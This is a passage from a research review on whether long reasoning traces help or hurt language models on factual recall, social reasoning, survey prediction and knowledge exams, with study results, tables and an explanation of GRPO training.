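GPT-4o then sorted the 13 solutions into seven groups by method, including counting objects, subtracting to check, and converting the numbers to binary. Solutions that introduced a new method contained 35.8 percent of the tokens, so nearly two thirds of the text repeated a method already used.

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92 percent of the outputs that contained a correct answer. The models produced slightly more solutions on easy problems than on hard ones. On elementary word problems, QwQ scored 96.9 percent with an average of 3.5 solutions and 742 tokens, while an ordinary mathematics model scored 96.3 percent with 213 tokens.

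Chen and colleagues' efficiency measure can't detect harm, because it counts an output as successful if any solution in it is right, even if the model later switches to a wrong answer. But they also trained QwQ on its own shorter solutions, and it then used 48.6 percent fewer tokens on MATH500 without losing accuracy. This suggests the repetition was mostly unnecessary, at least on those problems. Repetition may do more harm in factual answers, where a model can restate a wrong name until it settles on it.

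*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates wasted reasoning from harmful reasoning by finding the earliest point in a trace from which the model could already give the correct answer. Reasoning past that point is verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong. The models usually wrote far beyond that point, and harmful cases were more common in free-form questions than in multiple-choice ones. However, an early correct answer can be a lucky guess, so not every harmful case means that the model abandoned something it had worked out.

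Circular reasoning is harder to count, and there is less evidence on it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarizes work showing that DeepSeek-R1 tends to return to versions of a problem it has already explored. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes a different pattern, in which models facing hard mathematics problems switched approaches frequently and dropped promising ones too early, often with a word such as "alternatively". Wrong answers contained more switches than right ones. Some of that difference must come from problem difficulty, since harder problems produce both more switches and more errors.

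Over-explanation is usually measured by how much a model writes on questions that need little or no reasoning. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3-8B answered 95.9 percent of simple questions correctly with no thinking tokens, and most other models without thinking also scored above 90 percent. A reasoning trace of any length could therefore add only a few points of accuracy.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

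Several 2026 studies test judgements that seem less suited to step-by-step work than mathematics is. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, used three tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel. HiToM asks about nested beliefs, up to what one character thinks that another thinks that a third thinks, and beyond. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The hybrid Qwen3 models give the cleanest comparison:

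| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation makes models fail at complex social reasoning. In their tests, o3's score on HiToM fell from 83.8 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3 percent at the highest, and most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on the same benchmark were very long.

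But the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. R1's errors peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so many of them could be answers cut off by the limit. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6 percent, well above its score in either mode. If the limit also applied to o3's hidden trace, it could explain some of the fall at high effort.

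The format of the questions mattered too. HiToM lists many possible answers, and in their traces the models often looked for reasons to pick one of them instead of following the story. Without the list, Qwen3-8B scored 62.9 percent with thinking on and 51.0 percent with it off, so thinking raised its score by about 12 points instead of lowering it by about 8. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking harms a judgement best made directly. Following nested beliefs probably takes a lot of bookkeeping, as the shuffled cups do.

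Thinking can also change the outcome on many questions while having a small net effect on accuracy. Qwen3-32B answered 58 of the most deeply nested HiToM questions correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on, and 39 only with thinking off.

### Predicting how people answer surveys

Guessing how a particular person would answer a survey seems a better example of judgement by overall impression. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave three open models information about 500 participants in a long-running German survey. The fullest version included more than 700 of each person's past answers. The models then predicted the same people's answers to 183 other questions.

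Thinking changed average accuracy by less than 2 points for every model. The only statistically significant change was a gain of 1.6 points for Ministral 3. Accuracy here gives partial credit for answers close to the real one, so a model can score well by giving everyone a typical answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore also measured correlation across people, which shows whether a model predicts higher answers for those who gave higher ones. Thinking raised this correlation by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, and made no clear difference for Ministral 3.

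Deliberation did no measurable harm and helped two models tell people apart, but it made predictions 3 to 21 times slower. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, the versions with and without deliberation were trained separately, so the small differences may not come from the reasoning trace alone.

### How much depends on the model and the prompt

Defenders of long traces reply that the harm is often small, limited to certain models, or easy to remove with a better prompt. Two of the failures above largely disappeared when the prompt changed. When Gema and colleagues included 8 or 16 students with their grades in the prompt, longer reasoning no longer made predictions worse for almost any model. When Liu and colleagues told models to match license plates, reasoning did as well as direct answering. The models still wrote out their reasoning in both cases, so the harm came from their default approach.

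Examples don't always help, however. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked models whether 800 strings were palindromes, which read the same in both directions. With no examples in the prompt, thinking raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent. With four examples, it lowered accuracy from 95.2 to 88.6 percent. The published statistics imply that thinking made 55 right answers wrong and corrected only 2, and that nearly all the added errors were palindromes that the model rejected. The examples gave answers without working, which may have led the model to check less carefully, but Larni and colleagues did not test this.

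Gemma 4 31B showed almost no difference between modes on the same task, or on counting letters, finding a letter and picking the longest string. The palindrome result therefore holds for one 2026 model under one kind of prompt and doesn't support a general rule about tasks that involve individual characters.

Extended thinking can have opposite effects even on similar tasks. In everyday speech, "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, although in strict logic "some" is compatible with "all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models interpret "some" and "or" literally. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense trick questions, extended thinking instead helped a model get past a literal reading on questions about social intent. On questions about everyday physics, the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer after thinking further.

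## The view that the pattern comes from training, not from the task

The scratch-paper, recall and deliberation views all explain the pattern by what a task requires, while a fourth view explains it by what developers have rewarded. Reasoning models learned to write traces mainly on mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers, so they reason well in those subjects. A small gain on trivia or in conversation may then mean only that nobody has trained the model to think usefully about those tasks. If so, the gain should grow when researchers change the training and keep the task the same.

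### How a reward shapes the trace

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and each earns a reward r, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attempt's advantage A measures how it did compared with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

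If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The update makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, and the model writes new attempts. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

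Because the advantage applies to the whole attempt, training tends to reinforce any habit that makes a right answer more likely. Suppose a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time without checking, and a check lets it repair half its mistakes. Attempts with a check are then right 80 percent of the time, so their average reward is higher than the group's and they become more common. A wrong turn does not lower the reward if the model backtracks before it answers.

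Checking works well in mathematics because a model can often test its answer, for instance by substituting it into the equation. When a model checks a name it has recalled, it usually has only the same memory to consult, and checking may turn as many right answers wrong as it corrects. This difference comes from the task, so an explanation based on training still has to include the task.

Rewards also don't necessarily create these habits. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word "wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders. In 17 of 18 training runs on models that lacked the word, rewards raised accuracy while "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. The word became common when the earlier training data contained a lot of written reasoning, and rewards then often multiplied its use. But in one experiment, a model that had used "wait" 7.5 times per thousand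 tokens didn't use it once in 3 million tokens after 400 steps of reward training. Accuracy can therefore rise without the word, though the word is only a rough sign of checking.

### Rewards for remembering

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested whether models reason less well about facts than about mathematics. They added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. Closed-book scores rose for every model on both factual sets, by 0.8 points on average, while scores on competition mathematics fell slightly for the three open models. But GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, gained 1.2 points on mathematics, more than on either factual set. This test therefore gives the view little support.

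Their main experiment changed the training of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model made eight attempts at each TriviaQA question, earning 1 for an exact answer and 0.5 for a longer response that contained the answer. As a baseline, they trained another copy to imitate 40,000 of the original model's traces that had led to right answers.

| Closed-book test | Before training | Imitating its own correct traces | After reward training |
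|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The improvement is large on the kind of question used in training, modest elsewhere, and not statistically significant on SimpleQA. The TriviaQA gain was 27.1 points by exact match, but much of that must come from learning to answer in a short phrase.

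Training barely changed the traces. On TriviaQA, their average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to the wrong answer, "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model's whole trace was the correct "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

Training on trivia might also teach a model new facts. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They collected facts that Qwen3-8B had missed in three runs, then trained it on those whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large body of text and tested it on those whose subject and answer often did. The two sets shared no types of relation. Reward training raised accuracy on the test facts from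 0 to 10.1 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 0.96 percent. The model must therefore have become better at producing facts it had already stored.

Practice seems to matter more than the exact form of the reward. Accuracy reached 2.4 percent when the researchers collected the model's correct attempts once and trained it on them, and 9.6 percent when they kept collecting new attempts as the model improved.

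A prompt can supply some of the same skill. On questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 23.7 points below DeepSeek-R1 when the prompt asked only for an answer. The gap shrank to 7.5 points when the prompt told both models to work through the code hierarchy first.

### Direct answers as a reference

In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to use training to stop reasoning traces from harming factual answers. On TriviaQA, thinking changed 11.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right and 7.5 percent from right to wrong, though some of these changes are probably due to chance. Ordinary GRPO compares traces only with other traces, so it can reward a fairly good trace on a question that the model answers better without one.

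The MARGO method puts six attempts with thinking on and two with thinking off in the same group, so a right thinking attempt gets more credit on questions where thinking helps. Suppose three of the six thinking attempts are right. Among those six alone, the mean reward is 0.5, and a right attempt is 0.5 above it. If both attempts without thinking are also right, the group mean rises to 5/8, and a right thinking attempt is only 0.375 above it. If both are wrong, the mean falls to 3/8, and the same attempt is 0.625 above it.

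MARGO raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy with thinking on from 22.8 to 25.5 percent across six factual test sets, and Qwen3-8B's from 27.6 to 29.6 percent. Ordinary GRPO training on the same questions, with thinking always on, reached 23.3 and 27.9 percent. After MARGO training, thinking also changed fewer correct direct answers into wrong ones on the three test sets the researchers examined.

The method depends heavily on training on questions where the two modes clearly differed. When the training questions were chosen randomly from TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's average was almost the same as before training. A second weakness is that Qwen3-32B judged the answers in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what that judge accepts. The judge had the reference answers, which limits the problem.

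### Better answers or better traces

Critics of the training view can accept all these improvements but attribute them to better recall rather than more useful traces. A model that has become better at recalling Kipling may name him with or without a trace. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applies reward training to closed-book questions while forbidding any intermediate steps, so its improvements come mainly from recall itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare answers with and without a trace, both before and after training. Ma and Hewitt don't report this comparison for their trained model, but two other studies do for ordinary GRPO.

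| Study and test | Direct, before | With thinking, before | Direct, after | With thinking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 50.9% | 60.1% | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| Ying and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, Bamboogle | 14.4% | 40.8% | 16.8% | 40.8% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, six factual sets | 25.7% | 27.6% | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, six factual sets | 20.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 23.3% |

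The first row is a serious problem for the training view. Training on a different question set raised direct answers on TriviaQA by 10.5 points, and the 9-point gain from thinking disappeared. On Bamboogle, whose questions take several steps, thinking still added 24 points. The trained model was probably not putting its reasoning in its direct answers, because that should have helped on Bamboogle too. In the other study, the researchers trained separate copies for the two modes, and direct answers again improved more than answers with thinking, though only slightly. Ordinary rewards for factual accuracy can therefore shrink the gain from thinking.

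Another control gives the trained model's text to a model without that training. Ying and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write down useful facts, then had a frozen copy of the original model use them to answer multi-step questions. Without retrieved information, the frozen copy answered 30.0 percent correctly with the trained model's facts and 24.2 percent with the untrained model's. The text must have improved, since the same model read it in both cases, but it could have improved only by containing the answer more often.

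*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of control on questions about what characters believe and want. On the OpenToM stories, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.4 percent before training, 78.7 after reward training without traces and 89.1 after reward training with them. Reward training without traces therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone was the best method without traces, at 83.1 percent, 6 points below reward training with traces.

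The frozen original model's score rose from 46.4 to 74.7 percent when it received the trained model's traces with the final answer removed. The traces can still contain the answer in earlier steps, so this result has the same weakness as Ying and colleagues' result.

The results also depend on the choice of data. On ExploreToM, which models can solve with shortcuts, reward training without traces scored highest, at 96.1 percent, and training with traces scored lowest, at 94.3 percent. Zhong and colleagues found a simple rule that correctly answers 95 percent of Hi-ToM, the test of nested beliefs that Gong and colleagues used. The rule picks the place where the object was when one particular character left the scene.

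In mathematics, it is hard to train a model without reasoning traces. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with thinking off. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17 to 43 percent, but its answers also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Part of the model's internal activity distinguishes thinking on from thinking off. When the researchers reset that part to its value in the original model, three quarters of the improvement disappeared. The model had mostly moved its reasoning into the visible answer. A control without traces therefore also needs a limit on answer length, which short factual answers provide almost automatically.

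### Rewards for open-ended conversation

Some requests, such as one for a meal plan, have no single right answer that a program can check. Developers usually train for such requests with a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences to score responses. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had models write a trace before responding, and the reward model scored only the response. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 real user requests. For each model, they also trained a counterpart without traces, using the same requests and reward model.

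In all six pairs trained with GRPO, the model with traces averaged 3.3 to 8.2 points higher across three chat tests. The largest difference was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 44.0 with traces and 35.8 without. Language models graded these tests and might favor the same style as the reward model, but human raters also preferred the version with traces in the one pair they judged.

Results on knowledge were mixed. On a corrected version of MMLU, one Qwen thinking model scored 5.5 points lower than its partner without traces. On MATH-500, the thinking models had no substantial advantage. The training view predicts this result after training on chat, but the scratch-paper view predicts much the same, because the models without traces could also write their working in the response.

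This is probably the best evidence that new training can make traces useful on a new kind of task, because each baseline received equivalent training. But the two models in each pair have different weights. Without a test of the same trained model with and without traces, we can't rule out that practice with traces improved its responses even when it doesn't write one.

### Transfer from mathematics

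In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They trained one copy to imitate traces from a larger model and another by rewarding correct answers.

| Test | Before | Imitating traces | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
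| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

The two methods did about equally well on mathematics and science, but imitation badly damaged instruction-following. The four R1 distillations in the seventeen-dataset comparison learned by imitation, so their small gains outside mathematics could partly reflect how they learned to write traces. However, Huan and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not how much a trace changes it.

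Transfer also runs in the other direction, from chat to mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts. Training on mathematics problems scored by a checking program raised its MATH-500 score from 71.6 to 79.8 percent. Training on chat requests scored by a reward model raised it to 79.2 percent, and both reduced the number of reasoning errors by a similar amount. Mathematics training kept a clearer lead only on the AIME, with 14.3 percent against 11.7. Chat quality depended much more on the type of training. The chat-trained model had a 61.2 percent win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 29.9 percent for the mathematics-trained one.

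Responses in these runs could not exceed 3,072 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long traces. They do show that a higher mathematics score after training need not come from rewards for mathematical reasoning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a less even pattern, in which training on mathematics transferred best to other subjects, but mathematics itself was the hardest to improve by training on other subjects.

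### Habits that training amplifies

If rewards select useful habits, the habits that become more common should also accompany right answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested this on 15,282 traces from 15 open models, some trained to think and some not. They used GPT-4o to label each trace for nine behaviors, then calculated each behavior's lift, the accuracy of traces that contain it minus the accuracy of traces that don't.

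Thinking models corrected themselves, tested alternatives and expressed doubt much more often than the other models. In text-only models, the lifts for these behaviors were +12.4, +1.0 and −13.9 points, respectively. The lift for well-calibrated confidence was +79.6 points, but thinking models showed such confidence no more often than the others.

The last figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it judged whether the model's confidence was justified. Difficulty also distorts lift, since hard questions produce both doubt and errors. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore compared eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems. For the thinking model, accuracy was 27 points higher when a trace contained self-correction, 5 points higher when it tested alternatives, and about the same when it expressed doubt. At least on mathematics, then, self-correction, one of the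 three amplified behaviors, is associated with correct answers.

The benefit did not extend to every task. Among traces with at least one detected mistake, thinking models still reached the right answer 41 percent of the time on MATH-500, compared with 18 percent for the others. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, thinking models did worse, at 11 percent compared with 25 percent for the others.

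## Are the gains on knowledge exams hidden calculation?

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, long traces raised scores on four knowledge exams by an average of 5 points. This gain could come entirely from the questions that need a calculation, such as the physics problems in MMLU. If traces also help recall, scores should also rise on questions that need only an obscure fact.

### Splitting an exam by the equals sign

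Sprague and colleagues looked for a way to predict when chain of thought would correct a wrong direct answer. They trained a classifier on the words in the questions and the models' outputs, but it did no better than checking whether either contained an equals sign. They then used the equals sign to split the questions in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. In each row below, the last two columns add up to the total gain.

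| Exam and model | Questions with a sign | Total gain | From questions with a sign | From the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 10.9% | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 10.3% | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B | 10.6% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 44.1% | 17.7 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | 39.6% | 11.4 | 11.1 | 0.3 |

For GPT-4o on MMLU, this works out to a gain of about 23 points on questions with a sign and 2 points on the others. On MMLU-Pro, the gains are about 39 points and 1 point, respectively.

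According to the paper's summary, as much as 95 percent of the MMLU gain came from questions with a sign. Across the 14 models, that share ranged from 10 to 100 percent, with a median of about 62 percent. The share can be high even when the gain is very small, as with Llama 3.1 70B, where it was 94 percent of 1.9 points. Thirteen of the 14 models also gained on questions without a sign. The shares on MMLU-Pro were much more consistent, with a median of 89 percent.

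The results by subject mostly fit the idea that the gains come from calculation. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B gained about 24 points each in mathematics, business and chemistry, and many of the business questions involve sums of money. Medical genetics was among the model's three most improved MMLU subjects, but the rise from 93 to 97 percent is four questions out of 100.

### What the sign can miss

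The test also looks for an equals sign in the model's output, so it partly measures how the model worked. A model can calculate without an equals sign, for example by writing that half of a half is a quarter, or write "BP = blood pressure" without calculating anything.

The split can exaggerate the contrast if models write equations mainly when they know how to solve the problem. Suppose an exam has 100 calculation questions, and a model without steps gets 15 right in each half. With steps, it finds the right equation for each question in the first half and gets 45 right. It can't remember a formula for the other half, so it writes a paragraph without equations and still gets 15 right. The questions it answered with equations then show a gain of 60 percentage points and the rest show none, although all 100 needed a calculation and the average gain was 30 points.

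Questions with an equals sign also require knowledge. To calculate a car's kinetic energy, a model has to recall the formula before it can put in the numbers. If the trace helped it recall the formula, the gain would still appear on a question with an equals sign. The split therefore shows which questions gain, but not whether the trace helped with arithmetic or recall.

The marker would work even less well on reasoning models, because a trace of several thousand tokens is more likely to contain an equals sign. Counting only equals signs in the question would avoid this but would miss most word problems.

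### Subjects in a model trained to reason

Sprague and colleagues tested only prompted models. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tested 15 models, including one trained to write long traces, Alibaba's QwQ 32B. Each model answered MMLU questions with a single letter and then with reasoning. They grouped the exam's 57 subjects into 13 areas. The table compares QwQ with an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

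| Area | Average gain, 15 models | Qwen 32B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.0 | 13.9 | 22.7 |
| Physics | 11.5 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| Chemistry | 8.6 | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| Philosophy | 1.8 | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| Biology and medicine | 0.5 | −1.1 | 4.6 |
| Law | −0.9 | −2.3 | 10.5 |
| History | −1.4 | −2.0 | 4.1 |
| Political science | −3.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The ordinary Qwen model's gains largely fit the calculation account. QwQ also gained most in mathematics, but it gained 10.5 points in law and 19.7 in philosophy, where few questions need arithmetic.

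The gains in law and philosophy may not come from recall. Many law questions describe a case and ask how a rule applies to it, which takes inference. The philosophy group may include MMLU's "moral scenarios", which ask about two situations at once. Sprague and colleagues regard answering those as combining two simpler answers. History and medicine are closer to tests of memory, and QwQ gained about 4 points in each.

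Reasoning raised QwQ's overall score by 7.9 points and the ordinary model's by 1.5. It corrected 54.6 percent of QwQ's wrong direct answers and 33.9 percent of the ordinary model's, while both models changed a similar share of their right answers to wrong ones. Some of the difference may come from QwQ being less used to answering directly. When answering with only a letter, QwQ scored 77.7 percent, 1.8 points below the ordinary model, but with reasoning it scored 4.5 points above it. The unfamiliar format can therefore explain at most the 1.8-point gap, which is a little over a quarter of QwQ's extra gain.

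Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, compared effort settings on a combined set of questions from ten science benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Higher effort raised scores more on questions that involve mathematics than on those that don't. Overall, though, GPT-5 scored only 3.0 points higher at high effort than at low.

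### Medical questions labelled as recall or reasoning

Medical exams are a useful test because many of their questions need inference but no calculation. In one example, the model must choose a treatment for a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbor's tractor, with sweating, wheezing and contracted pupils. The signs point to pesticide poisoning, which doctors treat with atropine. Another question, about which element causes "blind staggers" in livestock (selenium), requires only recall.

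Both examples come from *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, by Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025). They trained a classifier on questions that experts had labelled as knowledge or reasoning, then applied it to 11 biomedical benchmarks. It agreed with the experts' labels on 81 percent of held-out questions, while a medical expert who independently labelled the same questions agreed on 79 percent. It classified only about a third of the benchmark questions as mainly reasoning.

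*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) used GPT-4o to label questions from French medical exams in the same way. A manual check of 858 labels found 8.4 percent clearly wrong. The first two rows below use Thapa and colleagues' benchmarks, and the other three use the French questions with one correct answer.

| Comparison | Gain on recall questions | Gain on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with steps minus direct | 8.5 | 4.7 |
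| o4-mini minus GPT-4o | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| o3 minus GPT-4o | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Distilled Llama 70B minus Llama 3.3 70B | −0.5 | 10.9 |

Only the first row compares a model with itself, and in that row scores rose more on recall questions than on reasoning questions. Labelling errors can't explain this, because reasoning questions misfiled as recall would probably have lowered the recall gain. Extra computation alone doesn't explain it either. When Thapa and colleagues sampled 64 answers and took the most common one, the score rose by only 2.2 points on recall and 0.5 on reasoning. This result partly answers Sprague and colleagues' suggestion that several direct answers might do as well as one chain of thought.

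The other rows compare different models, and on the French exams all of them were prompted to think step by step, so the ordinary models wrote some reasoning too. A limit of 8,192 tokens also cut off some of the open reasoning models before they answered. These comparisons are probably better evidence of what reasoning training adds to a short chain of thought than of the effect of having a trace at all.

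Even so, the larger gains on reasoning questions are evidence against the idea that a trace helps only with calculation, since diagnosing a patient rarely requires an equation. They fit a broader view in which the trace is scratch paper for linking facts as well as calculating. The 8.5-point gain on recall questions is harder to explain this way.

### Scoring the facts and the inferences separately

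*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) describes a method for scoring the trace itself, after GPT-4o divides it into steps. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose factual content agrees with medical textbooks. Information Gain measures how much the steps reduce another model's uncertainty about the right answer.

Perplexity measures uncertainty. For a one-token answer, it is 1 divided by the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.25 before the trace, 0.5 after the first step and 0.8 after the second. The perplexities are then 4, 2 and 1.25. The steps reduce perplexity by 2 and 0.75, so the Information Gain, which is the average reduction, is 1.375.

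This score says less about individual steps than it appears to, because the intermediate values cancel:

Information Gain = (starting perplexity − final perplexity) / number of steps

A trace that takes twice as many steps to reach the same final perplexity gets half the score, even if every step is sound. Longer traces could therefore explain part of the fall of about 39 percent that the study found after models learned to imitate reasoning traces.

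On four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy correlated more closely with the Knowledge Index than with Information Gain. On PubMedQA, which is based on research abstracts, the correlation was 0.90 for the Knowledge Index and 0.47 for Information Gain. However, the models were all variants of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and a few related models can easily produce high correlations. The result suggests that models with more accurate facts do better on medical exams, but it doesn't show that writing a trace helped them recall those facts.

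Li and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 462,000 mathematics problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then had the trained model answer science questions. They used R1 to extract general facts from the trained model's traces, leaving out details of the particular question, and gave those facts to the original Qwen2.5-7B.

The original model scored 63.7 percent on MMLU-Pro when given facts from the mathematics-trained model's traces, and 59.0 percent when given facts from its own. When the researchers turned the facts into separate quiz questions, the original model answered 82.5 percent correctly and the trained one 81.5 percent, so mathematics training had probably not taught the model these facts. The trained model seems to have become better at recalling relevant facts that both models knew.

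This is good evidence that recall contributes to exam gains, but choosing relevant facts is also part of solving a problem. If a list contains the right formula and nothing about ten other topics, the reader can infer how to approach the question. The researchers found no leaked answers in facts from 300 traces, but that check can't rule out this kind of hint.

Facts from R1, a much larger model, helped even more, raising Qwen2.5-7B's GPQA score from 35.3 to 47.2 percent. Mathematics training raised it only to 39.5 percent. Some of R1's facts may have been new to the smaller model, so the 12-point gain shows how much missing facts lowered its score, whether it had forgotten them or never learned them.

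### Eliminating options

On a multiple-choice exam, a trace can also help a model rule out wrong answers. In an example from Li and colleagues, a chemistry question asks which of four molecules has a particular symmetry. The model describes each molecule, rejects three and chooses the last. It doesn't calculate anything, and it needn't have seen the answer stated anywhere.

Elimination can produce sizeable gains. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among m remaining options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

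k + (1 − k) / m

With k = 0.6 and four options, accuracy is 70 percent. If a trace lets the model rule out two wrong options whenever it doesn't know the answer, m falls to 2 and accuracy rises to 80 percent. With ten options, ruling out two raises accuracy only from 64 to 65 percent. Elimination might therefore explain both part of the gain on MMLU questions without an equals sign and why so little of that gain remains on MMLU-Pro.

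Reasoning models can also find clues in the answer options themselves. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports a test that gave models the options without the question. Every reasoning model did better than every ordinary model, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above random guessing. A gain on a recall question can therefore come from working out which option looks most like an exam answer.

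Removing the options would prevent this, and it could also reveal more recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recognize an answer that they can't produce. The French data include open-ended questions, which a language model graded out of 100. Across the three pairs of models, the reasoning model's average advantage was 16.6 points on recall and 18.8 on reasoning, much closer together than on the multiple-choice questions.

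That result depends heavily on DeepSeek-V3, which scored slightly above GPT-4o on multiple-choice recall but 17 points below it on open-ended recall. Answers that didn't follow the expected format scored zero, so formatting may explain some of the drop. On the open-ended questions, o3 and GPT-4o differed by 10.0 and 15.3 points, almost the same as on the multiple-choice versions.

High scores also limit gains. On the French multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o had more room to improve on reasoning than on recall. o3 scored 16.0 points higher than GPT-4o on reasoning and 9.8 points higher on recall, but the contrast is narrower when measured by errors, which fell by 35 percent on reasoning and 28 percent on recall. The problem is greater for models released since these studies, because they make fewer errors on the older exams.

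### Data that would decide the matter

A better test would have people label questions as recall, inference or calculation before seeing any model's output. A hybrid model would then answer each question several times with thinking on and off, both with and without the multiple-choice options. If the gains come only from calculation, thinking should barely improve accuracy on recall questions. If thinking also helps the model recall facts, it should improve accuracy on those questions even without the options.

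Some of the data already exist in MedXpertQA, which supplied the expert labels that Thapa and colleagues used and has 589 knowledge questions and 1,861 reasoning questions. If thinking switched 20 percent of the knowledge answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.8 points, small enough to detect a true gain of 5 points.

For calculation questions, researchers could also give the model the relevant formula in one version and a calculator in another, then measure how much thinking still adds. If most of the gain disappeared with the formula, the model had been using the trace to recall it, whereas a gain that disappeared with the calculator would mean the model had been using the trace to do the arithmetic.

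## Does longer thinking make factual answers more accurate or only more frequent?

Guessing on a multiple-choice exam usually carries no penalty, but someone who asks a model for the year of an award would usually prefer "I don't know" to a wrong year. Researchers call declining to answer abstention. If longer thinking mainly leads a model to abstain less, the model can answer more questions correctly overall while a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong.

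In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They released the study in September 2025 and have since revised it, with experiments running until March 2026.

### Fourteen models with increasing amounts of thinking

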